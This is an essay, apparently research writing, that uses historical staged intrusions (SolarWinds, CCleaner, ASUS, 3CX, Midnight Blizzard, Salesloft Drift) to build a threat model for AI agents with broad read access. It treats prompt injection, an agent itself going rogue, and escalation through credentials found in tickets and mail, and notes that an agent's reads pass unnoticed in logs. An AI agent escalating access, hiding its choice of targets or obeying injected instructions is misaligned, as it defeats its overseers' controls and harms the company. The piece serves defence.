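# Staged Intrusions as a Threat Model for AI Agent Permissions

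## How intrusions are divided into stages, and what permissions are

A staged intrusion is a break-in to a computer network that happens in steps. The intruder gains limited access, looks around to work out which few systems or records are worth pursuing, and only then tries for deeper access. Security teams have studied multi-step intrusions by human attackers for about two decades. The pattern is relevant to AI because companies now give software assistants similarly limited access, such as permission to read most of a company's documents but change none of them. Read-only access may well be safe when the assistant does what its users ask. The concern is what a capable actor could do with it, whether that actor is an outsider who has found a way to steer the assistant or the assistant itself, pursuing something nobody asked for.

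Answering that question means writing a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what access they start with, what they want, and how they could get it. A threat model helps a defender decide which routes to close first, and its usefulness depends on how accurately it describes the way attackers proceed.

### Identities, permissions and agents

Every action on a company network happens under an identity, which is the account the system recognizes as acting. Some identities belong to people and some to programs. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves an identity, and whoever holds it can usually act as that identity. A permission is a rule that lets an identity do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as open a folder, edit a record, or create new accounts. A standing permission remains in force whether or not a current task needs it, while a task-scoped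 permission covers one task and ends when the task does.

Permissions vary in breadth and depth. Breadth is how many systems, accounts or records an identity can reach. Depth is how much the identity can do to what it reaches, from reading up to full administration. A payroll clerk who can change salaries in one database has narrow but fairly deep access. An AI assistant that can read nearly everything but change nothing has broad but shallow access.

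Breadth of access can turn into depth, so broad read access is a concern even though deleting a database does more obvious damage than reading one. A large company's files are likely to include a password that an employee once pasted into a document, and an identity with read-only permission can read it. That password is a stepping stone, which means something within reach that opens further access. Using it is escalation, which means gaining greater depth of access than one was given.

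An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, searching files or operating other software and choosing each step based on the one before. Like any program, it acts under an identity. It also chooses its next step partly from the text it reads, which most programs don't do. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Whoever wrote the instructions can use the agent's permissions for as long as the agent complies, and needs no credential to do so, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

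### The kill chain

The usual vocabulary for dividing an intrusion into stages comes from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In 2011 three of its employees, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, published *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, which describes an "intrusion kill chain" of stages that an intruder must complete in order. They adapted the idea from US military targeting doctrine, in which the stages are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Muller (2024) writes in *Cybersecurity in practice* that the kill chain led defenders to focus on particular attackers and their methods. Before then, defenders had mostly treated attacks as random and responded by patching flaws and blocking known malicious code.

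Its seven stages are these:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, often from public websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into a carrier, frequently an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the carrier reaches the target. Email attachments, websites and USB drives were the commonest routes that Lockheed Martin saw from 2004 to 2010.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, by way of a software flaw or a deceived user.
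5. Installation: the code leaves something behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, typically copying data out.

The model is attractive because, if an intruder has to complete every stage, "just one mitigation breaks the chain", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. They also argue that repeat attackers reuse tools and infrastructure, because rebuilding everything each time costs too much, and that each reused piece gives the defender something to recognize.

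The paper's evidence is three malicious emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first two, a day apart, shared a sender and a method. The third came almost three weeks later with a new sender, a new subject and a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the defenders knew about. The defenders still stopped it because it came through an address they had recorded during the second attempt and carried the same hidden program as both earlier emails. This is good support for the argument about reuse, though it comes from only one adversary and one unusually well-equipped target. It doesn't show what attackers do once inside a network, because all three attempts failed early and the row for actions on objectives reads "N/A" each time.

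### What happens after entry

That gap is serious for staged intrusions. Hutchins and colleagues put everything an intruder does inside the network into the seventh stage. This includes collecting, extracting and damaging data, as well as lateral movement, which means going from one system or account to another inside an organization. Triage, or deciding which of the things within reach are worth pursuing, has no stage of its own. The model places target selection in reconnaissance, before entry, when the intruder is still researching targets through sources such as conference proceedings. This order suits an attacker who already knows what they want much better than one who first gains a foothold, meaning an initial and usually low-privileged access, and then finds out what it is good for. The latter happened on a very large scale in the SolarWinds intrusion, which began with a tampered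 software update.

In a six-stage version of the chain, written for the training organization SANS in its *Security Intelligence*, Cloppert himself classifies the same activity differently, putting lateral movement and file listing under command and control. He concedes that an intruder's study of the surroundings could be called a kind of theft, but keeps it separate because it serves a different purpose, finding the sensitive data. He also says the stages do not form a strict line, since some can run in parallel and the early ones can swap places. The claim about breaking the chain therefore holds only where the intruder has no way around the blocked stage.

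The best-known criticism of the model came in 2014, after a year of large breaches at American retailers and banks. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that its first six stages all concern getting in and take relatively little time, whereas the seventh can last months and involve thousands of small steps. Engel also argued that the chain assumes malware throughout, so it misses insiders and intruders who simply log in remotely. Engel thought targeted attackers were thriving in the "infinite space between steps 6 and 7", and proposed software that detects changes in how users and computers behave. Engel had founded a company in that business, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the remedy, though hardly of the observation about time.

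Two weeks later, Mason (2014) replied in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* from the perspective of people who used the model every day. Mason granted that both complaints, about insiders and about the breadth of the seventh stage, were technically correct, but argued that a framework can be extended. Mason had seen teams split the seventh stage into sub-steps, and thought the other stages could be applied to a dishonest employee, who does reconnaissance internally, exploits weak controls and perhaps installs software.

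This is a reasonable defence of a working tool, but it keeps the names of the stages without the protections attached to them. For example, a firewall that blocks an outsider's probing does not stop an employee from browsing the company wiki. LevelBlue, a security company, published an attempt to match the seven stages to attacks by insiders, and only reconnaissance and actions on objectives appeared consistently. Reversing the order of the stages did not improve the match.

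### Models that divide the inside

Later models mostly restored the missing detail. Malone's *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, presented at the 2016 Black Hat security conference, relabelled the Lockheed Martin stages a "Perimeter Breach Kill Chain" and added two more chains after it. The first, an internal chain for gaining access to the systems that matter, runs from internal reconnaissance through internal exploitation, privilege escalation and lateral movement. The second, for manipulating the target system, also begins with reconnaissance. In this model, an intruder searches once from outside the company and twice after entry, first across its network and then around the chosen target.

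Most of the industry now uses ATT&CK, according to Muller. It is a public catalogue of intruder behaviour kept by MITRE, an American research organization. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a research programme that MITRE set up in 2010. Staff played known intruders inside a monitored section of MITRE's own network while colleagues tried to spot them. Everyone assumed that the intruder was already in, so ATT&CK began roughly at the point where the kill chain gives little detail. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics in the version for company networks, and the new entries include techniques that use AI or target it.

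A tactic in this scheme is the intruder's reason for doing something, and a technique is the means. Four of the tactics that MITRE lists bear directly on staged intrusions:

| Tactic | What the intruder is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn what the environment contains |
| Lateral movement | Move through the environment |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Collection | Gather data that serves the goal |

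A technique can be tagged with several tactics, and an intruder need not follow the tactics in order. Strom and colleagues say the kill chain differs from this scheme in being more abstract. They argue that high-level models help people understand an attacker's goals but do not show how one action leads to another or which defence counters which action.

MITRE at first treated collection as part of exfiltration, the removal of data from the network, because the two looked like a single act. It later separated them because an intruder may gather information well before removing it, and a defender can detect the two in different places. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads widely, which may have finished the relevant reading long before any data leaves the company.

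ATT&CK has tactics for discovery (learning what is there) and collection (gathering what matters), but none for triage, the step of deciding what matters. That decision takes place in the intruder's head or in an AI model's reasoning, and the logs show only which file came next. MITRE also didn't design the catalogue with insiders in mind; Strom and colleagues describe its focus as external adversaries. They warn that the use of valid accounts is normal in any organization and rarely justifies an alert without further context. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split the defense evasion tactic into two, one of which, stealth, includes passing for normal behaviour. A human intruder has to work to do this, whereas an agent reading files it has permission to read already looks normal in the logs.

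The other successor, the Unified Kill Chain, merges the two approaches. Microsoft dates the 18-stage model to 2017 and credits it to Paul Pols, working with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University. Pols developed it in a master's thesis on the hacking group Fancy Bear and, as Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* sets out, grouped the stages into initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives. The model allows for intruders who repeat stages, such as one in an example from the training company TryHackMe who takes over one machine and then returns to reconnaissance to reach the next. Intruders can also skip stages. According to *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of notes on Pols's white paper, an intruder whose first foothold gives enough access can go straight to the objective. A very broad read permission makes this more likely, since what the intruder wants may already be readable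 from the first foothold.

### An agent starts inside

Unlike every intruder in the 2011 model, an authorized agent starts inside the company's systems. The company chose it, installed it, gave it an identity and maintains its connection. Mail filters, antivirus software, patches and firewalls protect the stages before actions on objectives, so an agent that goes wrong on its own never encounters them. In a prompt injection, a filter might catch the hidden instructions before they reach the agent, but they arrive as ordinary text through a channel the agent is supposed to read, with no malicious program for antivirus software to recognize.

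This weakens the claim that one mitigation is enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has a defence at each of the seven stages, and each has a 30% chance of stopping an intruder, independently of the others. An outsider who must pass all seven gets through with probability 0.7^7, or about 8%. An actor who starts at the seventh stage gets through 70% of the time. Real defences are neither equally effective nor independent, but the outsider would still be less likely to get through. The kill chain favours the defender because it offers many chances to stop an intruder, and that advantage is lost against an authorized agent that has only one stage to pass.

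Hutchins and colleagues drew up a table of defences for each stage, with columns for detecting, denying, disrupting, degrading, deceiving and destroying. For actions on objectives, they proposed audit logs to detect the intruder, limits on network traffic to slow the intruder's work, and a honeypot (a decoy system) to deceive the intruder. They left the "deny" cell for that stage empty. Malone's slides list "granular resource authorization", meaning narrower permissions, as the way to prevent internal reconnaissance, and that entry would also fit the empty cell.

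## How intruders chose a few targets from thousands of footholds

The SolarWinds campaign is probably the best-documented case of intruders who got in first and picked their targets afterwards. SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organizations use to monitor the devices on their networks. In early 2020, intruders inside SolarWinds' systems added a hidden backdoor (a secret way in) to Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered update, and the intruders then pursued roughly one in 200 of them.

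The intruders had already chosen the supplier, SolarWinds. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) suggests that SolarWinds' website probably drew them to the company because it named dozens of customers, including defence contractors and federal agencies. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they had been inside the company for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could alter Orion. By then they probably had a good idea of who used Orion, but they couldn't have known which customers would install the altered update on a machine they could reach.

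### Waiting, reporting and choosing

Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) reconstructs the timing, partly from dates SolarWinds had published. The intruders finished building the backdoor at the end of February 2020, and customers began to receive it in late March. It then lay dormant for at least two weeks, though *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, from FireEye, the security company that exposed the campaign, gives a random delay of 12 to 14 days. Microsoft estimates that the operators spent the next month or so selecting victims and preparing separate tools and servers, and started working by hand inside victims' networks as early as May. In June they removed the backdoor code from SolarWinds' systems, perhaps because they had enough interesting targets by then.

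Microsoft inferred the month of selection from the dates on either side of it, so that month covers only the time before the first hands-on work. The operators kept choosing targets after that. *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, by the network traffic analysis company Netresec, shows a machine at the security firm Qualys moving to the next stage on 22 July. Removing the code in June stopped the supply of new footholds, but the operators could still pick from the ones they had.

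According to Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, the backdoor first reported the name of its internal network, which often resembles the organization's name, and then which security products the machine had. The operators' server could instruct it to keep reporting, stop, or move to the next stage. The default instruction was to keep reporting, which meant the operators had not yet decided. Each instruction also set the wait before the next report, from about an hour to a month.

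One customer posted an example of such an exchange on SolarWinds' community forum. The assessment took just over three days and used two small pieces of information. On 4 July the backdoor sent the network's name and, about an hour later, the name of a security product. It reported nothing new on the next two days, and on 7 July the server sent it a command to stop.

Information this thin sometimes misled the operators. On 22 May a backdoor finished reporting from a network called "WincoreWindows", and by 26 May the operators had selected it. Netresec infers that they mistook the network for Microsoft's. It belonged to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors, and the operators apparently dropped it. In June they selected another machine, on a network whose name ended in "msft", three days after the machine first reported.

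### How many they chose

Published counts of the chosen organizations differ, mainly because they cover different groups. Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020), published four days after the campaign became public, covered only Microsoft customers. It reported that the intruders had "targeted more precisely" more than 40 of them, about 80% in the United States, and Microsoft expected the number to grow. Two months later, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), a US official gave the government's count as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and warned that investigators might find more. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, a figure TechTarget dates to 7 May 2021.

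| Source | Count | Share of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2020 | More than 40 of its customers | At least 0.22% |
| White House, February 2021 | About 100 companies | 0.56% |
| White House, with agencies included | About 109 organizations | 0.61% |
| SolarWinds, May 2021 | Fewer than 100 customers | Below 0.56% |

The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some victims twice. The government's figure may also include organizations that the intruders reached by another route, since *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions an investigation into other ways in. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, and its estimate rests on a sample of network data. But Netresec, which had no such interest, reached a similar result from the same kind of data. It estimated that about 99.5% of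 installed backdoors never got past the first stage, which would mean that about 90 out of 18,000 did. SecurityWeek mentions early reports of more than 250 victims, which now look too high.

The 18,000 figure overstates how many working footholds the intruders had. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the company's original filing, in which SolarWinds said it had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed fewer than 18,000 might have installed an altered version. SolarWinds later explained that the figure came from download records. Some customers never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact anyone. The intruders therefore pursued a larger share of their working footholds than the table shows. If only half the downloads had produced a working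 foothold, for example, 100 victims would still be only 1.1% of those footholds.

### Targets fixed in advance and targets chosen after looking

In three other campaigns, intruders also used tampered software to reach many machines and then pursued very few of them. The campaigns differ in how much the intruders knew about their targets beforehand.

In 2017 intruders altered CCleaner, a program for tidying up PCs. Avast, which had bought CCleaner's maker two months before the tampering was discovered, counted 2.27 million PCs with the altered version. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that 1,646,536 of them contacted the intruders' server and that 40 received a second, more capable program. That is 0.0018% of the installations, or 0.0024% of the PCs that made contact. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the SolarWinds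 figures, which are for organizations rather than PCs. Avast cautions that delivery of the second program to a company's PC doesn't prove the intruders got into that company's network.

The CCleaner operators had a list of companies they wanted to reach, but they kept changing it. Their server compared each machine with lists of network names, internet addresses and computer names, according to the research group Cisco Talos, which examined files taken from the server. Avast concluded from the server's records that the operators were also adding companies after seeing which machines had become available. The two companies with the most affected PCs were missing from the final list, which suggests that the operators removed them after reaching them.

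The ASUS campaign came closest to using a fixed list of targets. Between June and November 2018, intruders distributed an altered version of the program that updates ASUS computers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software had installed it, and estimates that the worldwide total may have exceeded a million. The altered program contained the hardware addresses of more than 600 network adapters. It compared these with the addresses of the computer it was running on and downloaded a second program only if one matched.

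The victim rate is unknown. Dividing 600 by a million gives 0.06%, but nobody knows how many listed machines the update reached, and some addresses belonged to virtual adapters or modems that many users shared. Kaspersky's fuller report found that the intruders guarded against shared addresses by checking a second address. It also describes 230 samples of the malware containing 14 different lists of eight to 307 entries each. The intruders could therefore change the targets from one copy to the next, though each copy's list was fixed. *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, leaves open whether the intruders knew their targets beforehand or developed the list quickly as they went. Even if they knew beforehand, they must have got the hardware addresses from somewhere, so they had probably done some reconnaissance earlier. In related attacks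 through video games, the malware instead collected details of each machine, which let the intruders choose targets later.

The 3CX attack is closer to SolarWinds. 3CX makes phone software for businesses, and intruders altered its desktop program in a campaign that ran from late 2022 until security companies exposed it in March 2023. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) notes that the company had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, but that the attack affected only a subset of systems. The altered program waited one to four weeks before a first tool collected system information and browser history. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023) found a full backdoor on fewer than ten machines and noted the intruders' particular interest in cryptocurrency companies. According to a Wired report reproduced in Schneier's *North Korea Hacking Cryptocurrency Sites with 3CX Exploit*,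 the hackers had "combed through" the infected victims to find these companies. A percentage would be misleading, because Kaspersky counted only the machines it could see and the 600,000 are customers worldwide.

An intruder with a fixed list can only find targets they already know about, but their code can check for a match without sending anything back. An intruder who looks first has to collect information from every foothold, but can discover targets they had never heard of. The second approach matters more for an AI agent with broad read access. Someone who hijacks the agent doesn't need to know in advance which project or employee is worth pursuing, because they may well find out from the files it can read.

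### What triage requires

Each of these campaigns needed identifying information that was easy to collect, a rule for choosing targets, and the ability to wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that breaking further into one organization by hand takes 100 hours, and that reading its network name and deciding whether to pursue it takes one minute. Pursuing all 18,000 footholds would take 1.8 million hours. Reading all 18,000 names would take 300 hours, and pursuing the best 100 would take another 10,000. Triage cuts the work by more than 99%, and would be worthwhile even if a fair number of the chosen targets were as poor as the window maker.

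These savings let a small team run a broad campaign. Avast counted 83 connections that the operator made to the main CCleaner server to set it up, monitor it and fix faults. Few were at weekends, so Avast guessed that running the server was somebody's day job. As far as anyone knows, people chose the targets in all these campaigns, although intruders have since used AI to sort stolen data.

The intruders seem to have valued targets for two reasons. Some targets, such as government agencies in the SolarWinds case, held information the intruders wanted. Others could help them break into more organizations. The White House briefing pointed out that many of the affected companies were technology companies whose products could help launch further intrusions, and Netresec's list of targets includes Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other security suppliers. Avast saw the same interest in internet providers,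 hosting companies and domain registrars. The 3CX campaign shows how one tampered product can lead to another. It began when a 3CX employee installed a trading program that the same intruders had already altered.

Lasting access lets the operators postpone decisions about some footholds. They can pursue the obvious targets, leave the doubtful ones reporting, and come back when they have more information or time. Standing permissions give whoever controls an agent the same option, which task-scoped permissions largely remove.

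The comparison with agents has an important limit, because the SolarWinds operators chose to hold back at first, whereas a read-only agent would be restricted by permissions that the company sets and enforces. FireEye documented that the backdoor, once activated, could transfer files, run programs and disable services. Its makers had designed it to ignore such commands in its first stage. These campaigns therefore show that capable intruders find broad, shallow reconnaissance worthwhile and that it helps them choose targets. They are much weaker evidence of how often an intruder with truly shallow access manages to deepen it. The campaigns also involved choosing between organizations or machines, while an agent would usually be choosing between records and systems inside one company.

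### Why most footholds stayed quiet

By pursuing only a few targets, the intruders saved work and stayed hidden. Every customer had received much the same altered software, so a discovery at any one of them could expose the operation at all of them, and the intruders could lose every foothold. If each hand-run intrusion independently had a 1% chance of exposing the campaign, the probability that it was still secret would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 intrusions, and 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, after 1,000.

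Microsoft saw this restraint in its own data. Most of the machines it examined had contacted the intruders' server but showed no significant activity afterwards. On the handful where further connections soon followed, the operators kept the second program as separate as they could from the Orion backdoor. Microsoft believes they considered the backdoor too valuable to lose and hoped it would survive if a defender found the second program. FireEye found that the operators also removed backdoors once they could log in through legitimate remote access.

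The ASUS code was even quieter. On a machine that wasn't on the list, it ran but did nothing a user was likely to notice. Kaspersky judged that this made the tampering "almost impossible to discover". It discovered the campaign in January 2019, then searched for public signs of the attack and found a June 2018 Reddit thread in which a user had posted a picture of an odd-looking ASUS update. Other users discussed it, and someone uploaded a file to a malware-checking site, but the file was apparently a clean copy of the updater.

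FireEye, a SolarWinds customer and one of the few victims the intruders had pursued, uncovered the campaign. In early December 2020 it noticed an unusual login involving an employee's multi-factor authentication, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and the investigation led back to Orion. By then the campaign had been running for nine months, and no one had uncovered it through the thousands of footholds the intruders had not pursued.

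### How the choices came to light

The intruders' selection of targets left records that investigators later used to identify those targets. The SolarWinds backdoor sent its reports inside requests to the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses, and various organizations keep logs of such requests. Once the operators had selected a machine, its requests carried a marker indicating the selection. After the campaign became public, a researcher using the name VriesHd published more than 35,000 addresses from these requests, and Netresec decoded them. It found 23 internal network names with the marker, two of them belonging to Cisco, and described nine of the 23 as confirmed. It then spent a week contacting the organizations, many of which already knew.

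The 23 names come to 0.13% of the 18,000 downloads, but 23 is a minimum because the public logs did not contain every request. The operators selected each machine on the list but did not necessarily steal anything from it, as the window maker's case shows.

In the other campaigns, the evidence was in different places. The CCleaner operators kept a database of every machine that had reported and every machine that had received the second program. Talos at first had only four days of records, covering more than 700,000 machines and 20 deliveries. One of its researchers, Craig Williams, told Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* that the attackers had used a "giant net" but wanted only a tiny fraction of the machines they caught. Avast, with help from US law enforcement, then found a backup that went back to 18 August, which doubled the number of known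 deliveries to 40. In the ASUS campaign, the code itself contained the addresses of the targets. Kaspersky recovered about 600 of these and released a tool that let people check whether their computer was listed.

This evidence became useful only after someone discovered the campaign. A defender who didn't yet know about the SolarWinds backdoor had little reason to decode its lookup requests, even though the logs already contained the names.

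The same dependence on discovery limits what we can infer from the ratios. All four campaigns were caught, and intruders who chose even fewer targets, or avoided customers as capable as FireEye, would have been less likely to be caught. We also can't tell from these cases how common this kind of selection is, because nobody knows how many campaigns stayed hidden. Even for SolarWinds, Idaho National Laboratory considers the full impact hard to estimate, because the intruders probably left other backdoors that nobody has found.

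## How access to mail and customer records led further

The SolarWinds operators had access that let them do much more than read, so their campaign doesn't show how far an intruder can get by reading alone. Two later cases are more informative. In the first, intruders read Microsoft employees' email, found passwords and keys in it, and used what they found to go after source code and internal systems. In the second, an intruder copied customer records from hundreds of companies and searched them for credentials, though it is much less clear what those credentials gave access to.

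### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 it got into an old test account at Microsoft by trying common passwords. The account had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), company policy would require this protection if the same team set up that test environment today. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later (Microsoft, 2024).

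The account in the test environment, which should have been nearly worthless to a spy, led the intruders to an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used that application to give their own programs access to employees' mailboxes. This first step was ordinary privilege escalation, because it involved changing permissions, which an identity limited to reading can't do. The case is therefore evidence about read-only access only from the point when the intruders could read the mailboxes.

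The intruders then opened a "very small percentage" of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and copied some messages and attachments. Microsoft's investigation indicated that they were initially looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, which would explain their interest in security staff. In January the company had no evidence that they had reached source code, production systems or customers' systems.

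In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail "to gain, or attempt to gain," further access. This had included access to some source code repositories and internal systems, but the report does not make clear how many attempts succeeded. Customers had emailed Microsoft some of the secrets found in the stolen mail. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the intruders had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

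The attack also continued after Microsoft had found it and, on 12 January, begun shutting the intruders out. Some parts of it, such as password guessing, were up to ten times heavier in February than in January. Even with the mailboxes closed, the intruders still had the mail they had already copied, and any password in it worked until somebody changed it. Microsoft thought the group might also be using the mail to work out where to attack next. If so, the intruders were choosing targets on their own computers, where Microsoft had no logs.

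Some of the stolen mail was correspondence with US federal agencies. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* required every affected agency to identify the full content of its stolen correspondence and analyse the security consequences by 30 April 2024. Agencies with exposed credentials also had to replace them immediately and check their account logs for misuse. When CISA (2024) made the directive public on 11 April, it warned that the theft might have affected other organizations too.

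Microsoft found the intrusion after six or seven weeks by reviewing logs of how programs had accessed mailboxes and using what it already knew about the group. The intruders had sent their traffic through home internet connections that legitimate users shared, so a list of suspicious IP addresses would have been of little use.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records. Each connection relied on a token, a credential that lets one program use another without a person's password, and Salesloft held the tokens. Anyone who stole the tokens could read many companies' records without breaking into any of them directly.

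According to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*, the security firm Mandiant traced the August 2025 theft to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder had access to that account from March to June, spent months on reconnaissance, and got into Drift's cloud environment, where the tokens were.

Google's threat intelligence group investigated the campaign and published its findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of support cases, user lists, sales data and other records from numerous companies. The intruder then searched the copies for secrets such as passwords and keys to cloud services. Google judged that collecting credentials was the main purpose. Because the intruder searched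 the records after exporting them, the affected companies could have seen the export in their logs but not the search.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the intrusion. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of records it held. Over the next two days, the intruder counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and checked how much data the system would release. After almost 48 hours without activity, the intruder returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job.

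The export began about 109 hours after the first login. A defender watching only for a large export would have had three minutes to react, but one who noticed an integration counting records and studying workflows on 14 August would have had more than three days. Cloudflare noticed neither the early activity nor the export. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August and notified Cloudflare on 23 August, which is how it learned that it was a victim. Drift had its own user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, so Cloudflare could disable it without affecting other accounts. This is one practical argument for giving each AI agent a separate identity.

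Cloudflare then searched the stolen text, as the intruder presumably had, and found 104 tokens for its own services. It had never asked customers to send secrets in support cases, but customers sometimes paste in keys or logs when they want help with a fault. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

There is less evidence here than in Microsoft's case that the records led to further access. On 9 August, three days before the first login, the same intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know the token's source but suggests it may have come from another Drift victim's records. In November 2025, Salesforce reported that someone might have accessed its customers' data through applications from Gainsight, which makes customer relationship software. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025)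 notes that Gainsight had earlier confirmed being a victim of the Drift campaign. Credentials stolen in that campaign may have led to the Gainsight incident, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

The same pattern appeared in June 2026 at Klue, a company that sells information about business competitors. *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes how an intruder stole Klue's integration tokens and used them to copy customer records, including support cases. More than a dozen organizations, several of them security companies, confirmed that the breach had affected them. The intruder got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired, according to Datadog Security Labs, so the entry point was much like Microsoft's forgotten test account.

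### The two cases side by side

| | Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Initial permission | An old test account, which led to a test application with elevated access | Stolen tokens for Drift's connections to customers' Salesforce systems |
| What the intruders read | A very small percentage of corporate mailboxes | Support cases, accounts, user lists and sales data |
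| What they sought | At first, information about themselves | Mainly credentials |
| What it opened | Some source code repositories and internal systems | Nothing known at Cloudflare; unclear elsewhere |
| How and when it came to light | Microsoft reviewed mail-access logs and found it on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after entry | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August 2025, 12 days after the first known use; Cloudflare heard on 23 August |

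Midnight Blizzard seems to have searched the mail for intelligence and found in it the means to gain further access. An actor with broad read access therefore doesn't need a plan to escalate, because it may find the means while reading for another purpose. The same is true of an AI agent that searches a company's mail to answer an ordinary question.

### How often workplace records contain secrets

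Most of the available measurements come from companies that sell tools for finding exposed secrets. The most useful is probably GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), because it gives rates per item. GitGuardian found secrets in 6.1% of tickets in the task and bug tracker Jira and 2.4% of corporate channels in the messaging service Slack. The two rates aren't comparable, since one channel can hold thousands of messages and a ticket is usually short. At the Jira rate, an identity that could read 10,000 tickets would have access to about 610 that contain secrets.

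Not all of those secrets would still work, but GitGuardian's *Secrets leaked outside the codebase* reports that many of the ones in Jira still worked when the company found them. It also explains that secrets get there when support staff paste in a credential to reproduce a fault, or when an engineer attaches a log that happens to contain one. The ticket or chat thread then stays searchable for years.

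GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examines where companies' secrets turn up. In 2025, 68% of incidents involved only code, 28% involved only workplace tools such as Slack, Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence, and 4% involved both. A company that scanned only its code would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the incidents. GitGuardian's risk score rated 56.7% of those missed incidents critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. The gap is 13 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms, although the report's summary describes it as "13% more likely".

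Secrets are also more common where people feel safe. GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. More than 64% of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, even though anybody could find them in public code. There is little reason to expect companies to replace a password faster when it has appeared only in an internal ticket.

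*The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025), from a second vendor, Entro Security, gives a higher share outside code, at 43% of exposed secrets in the first half of 2025, with about 14% in collaboration and messaging apps. The two companies' figures probably differ partly because they count different things in different customers' systems. Both companies also benefit if the problem looks large, so the exact percentages deserve some skepticism. Cloudflare had no such incentive when it reported 104 tokens in its own support cases, which is decent evidence that the problem is real. But that count covers only Cloudflare's own tokens, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of cases.

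None of these figures measures how many of the secrets would give a reader deeper access than they already had, which matters most for escalation. Some secrets open only a test system or trivial data. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are inherently low-impact, so the rest would be at least somewhat useful to an intruder.

### Were the stored secrets to blame, or the broad reading?

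One could argue that the problem in both cases was the exposed secrets, not the read access. Nobody should put a password in an email or a support ticket, and if nobody had, the intruders would have had a lot of correspondence but no way to go further. On this view, a company should remove secrets from its emails and tickets, and can then let its staff and software read widely.

CISA's directive comes close to isolating the effect of credentials in stolen mail, because it covers agencies whose mail the same intruders stole from the same company. All of these agencies had to work out what the intruders had learned, but those whose stolen mail contained credentials also had to assume that the intruders could get into their systems.

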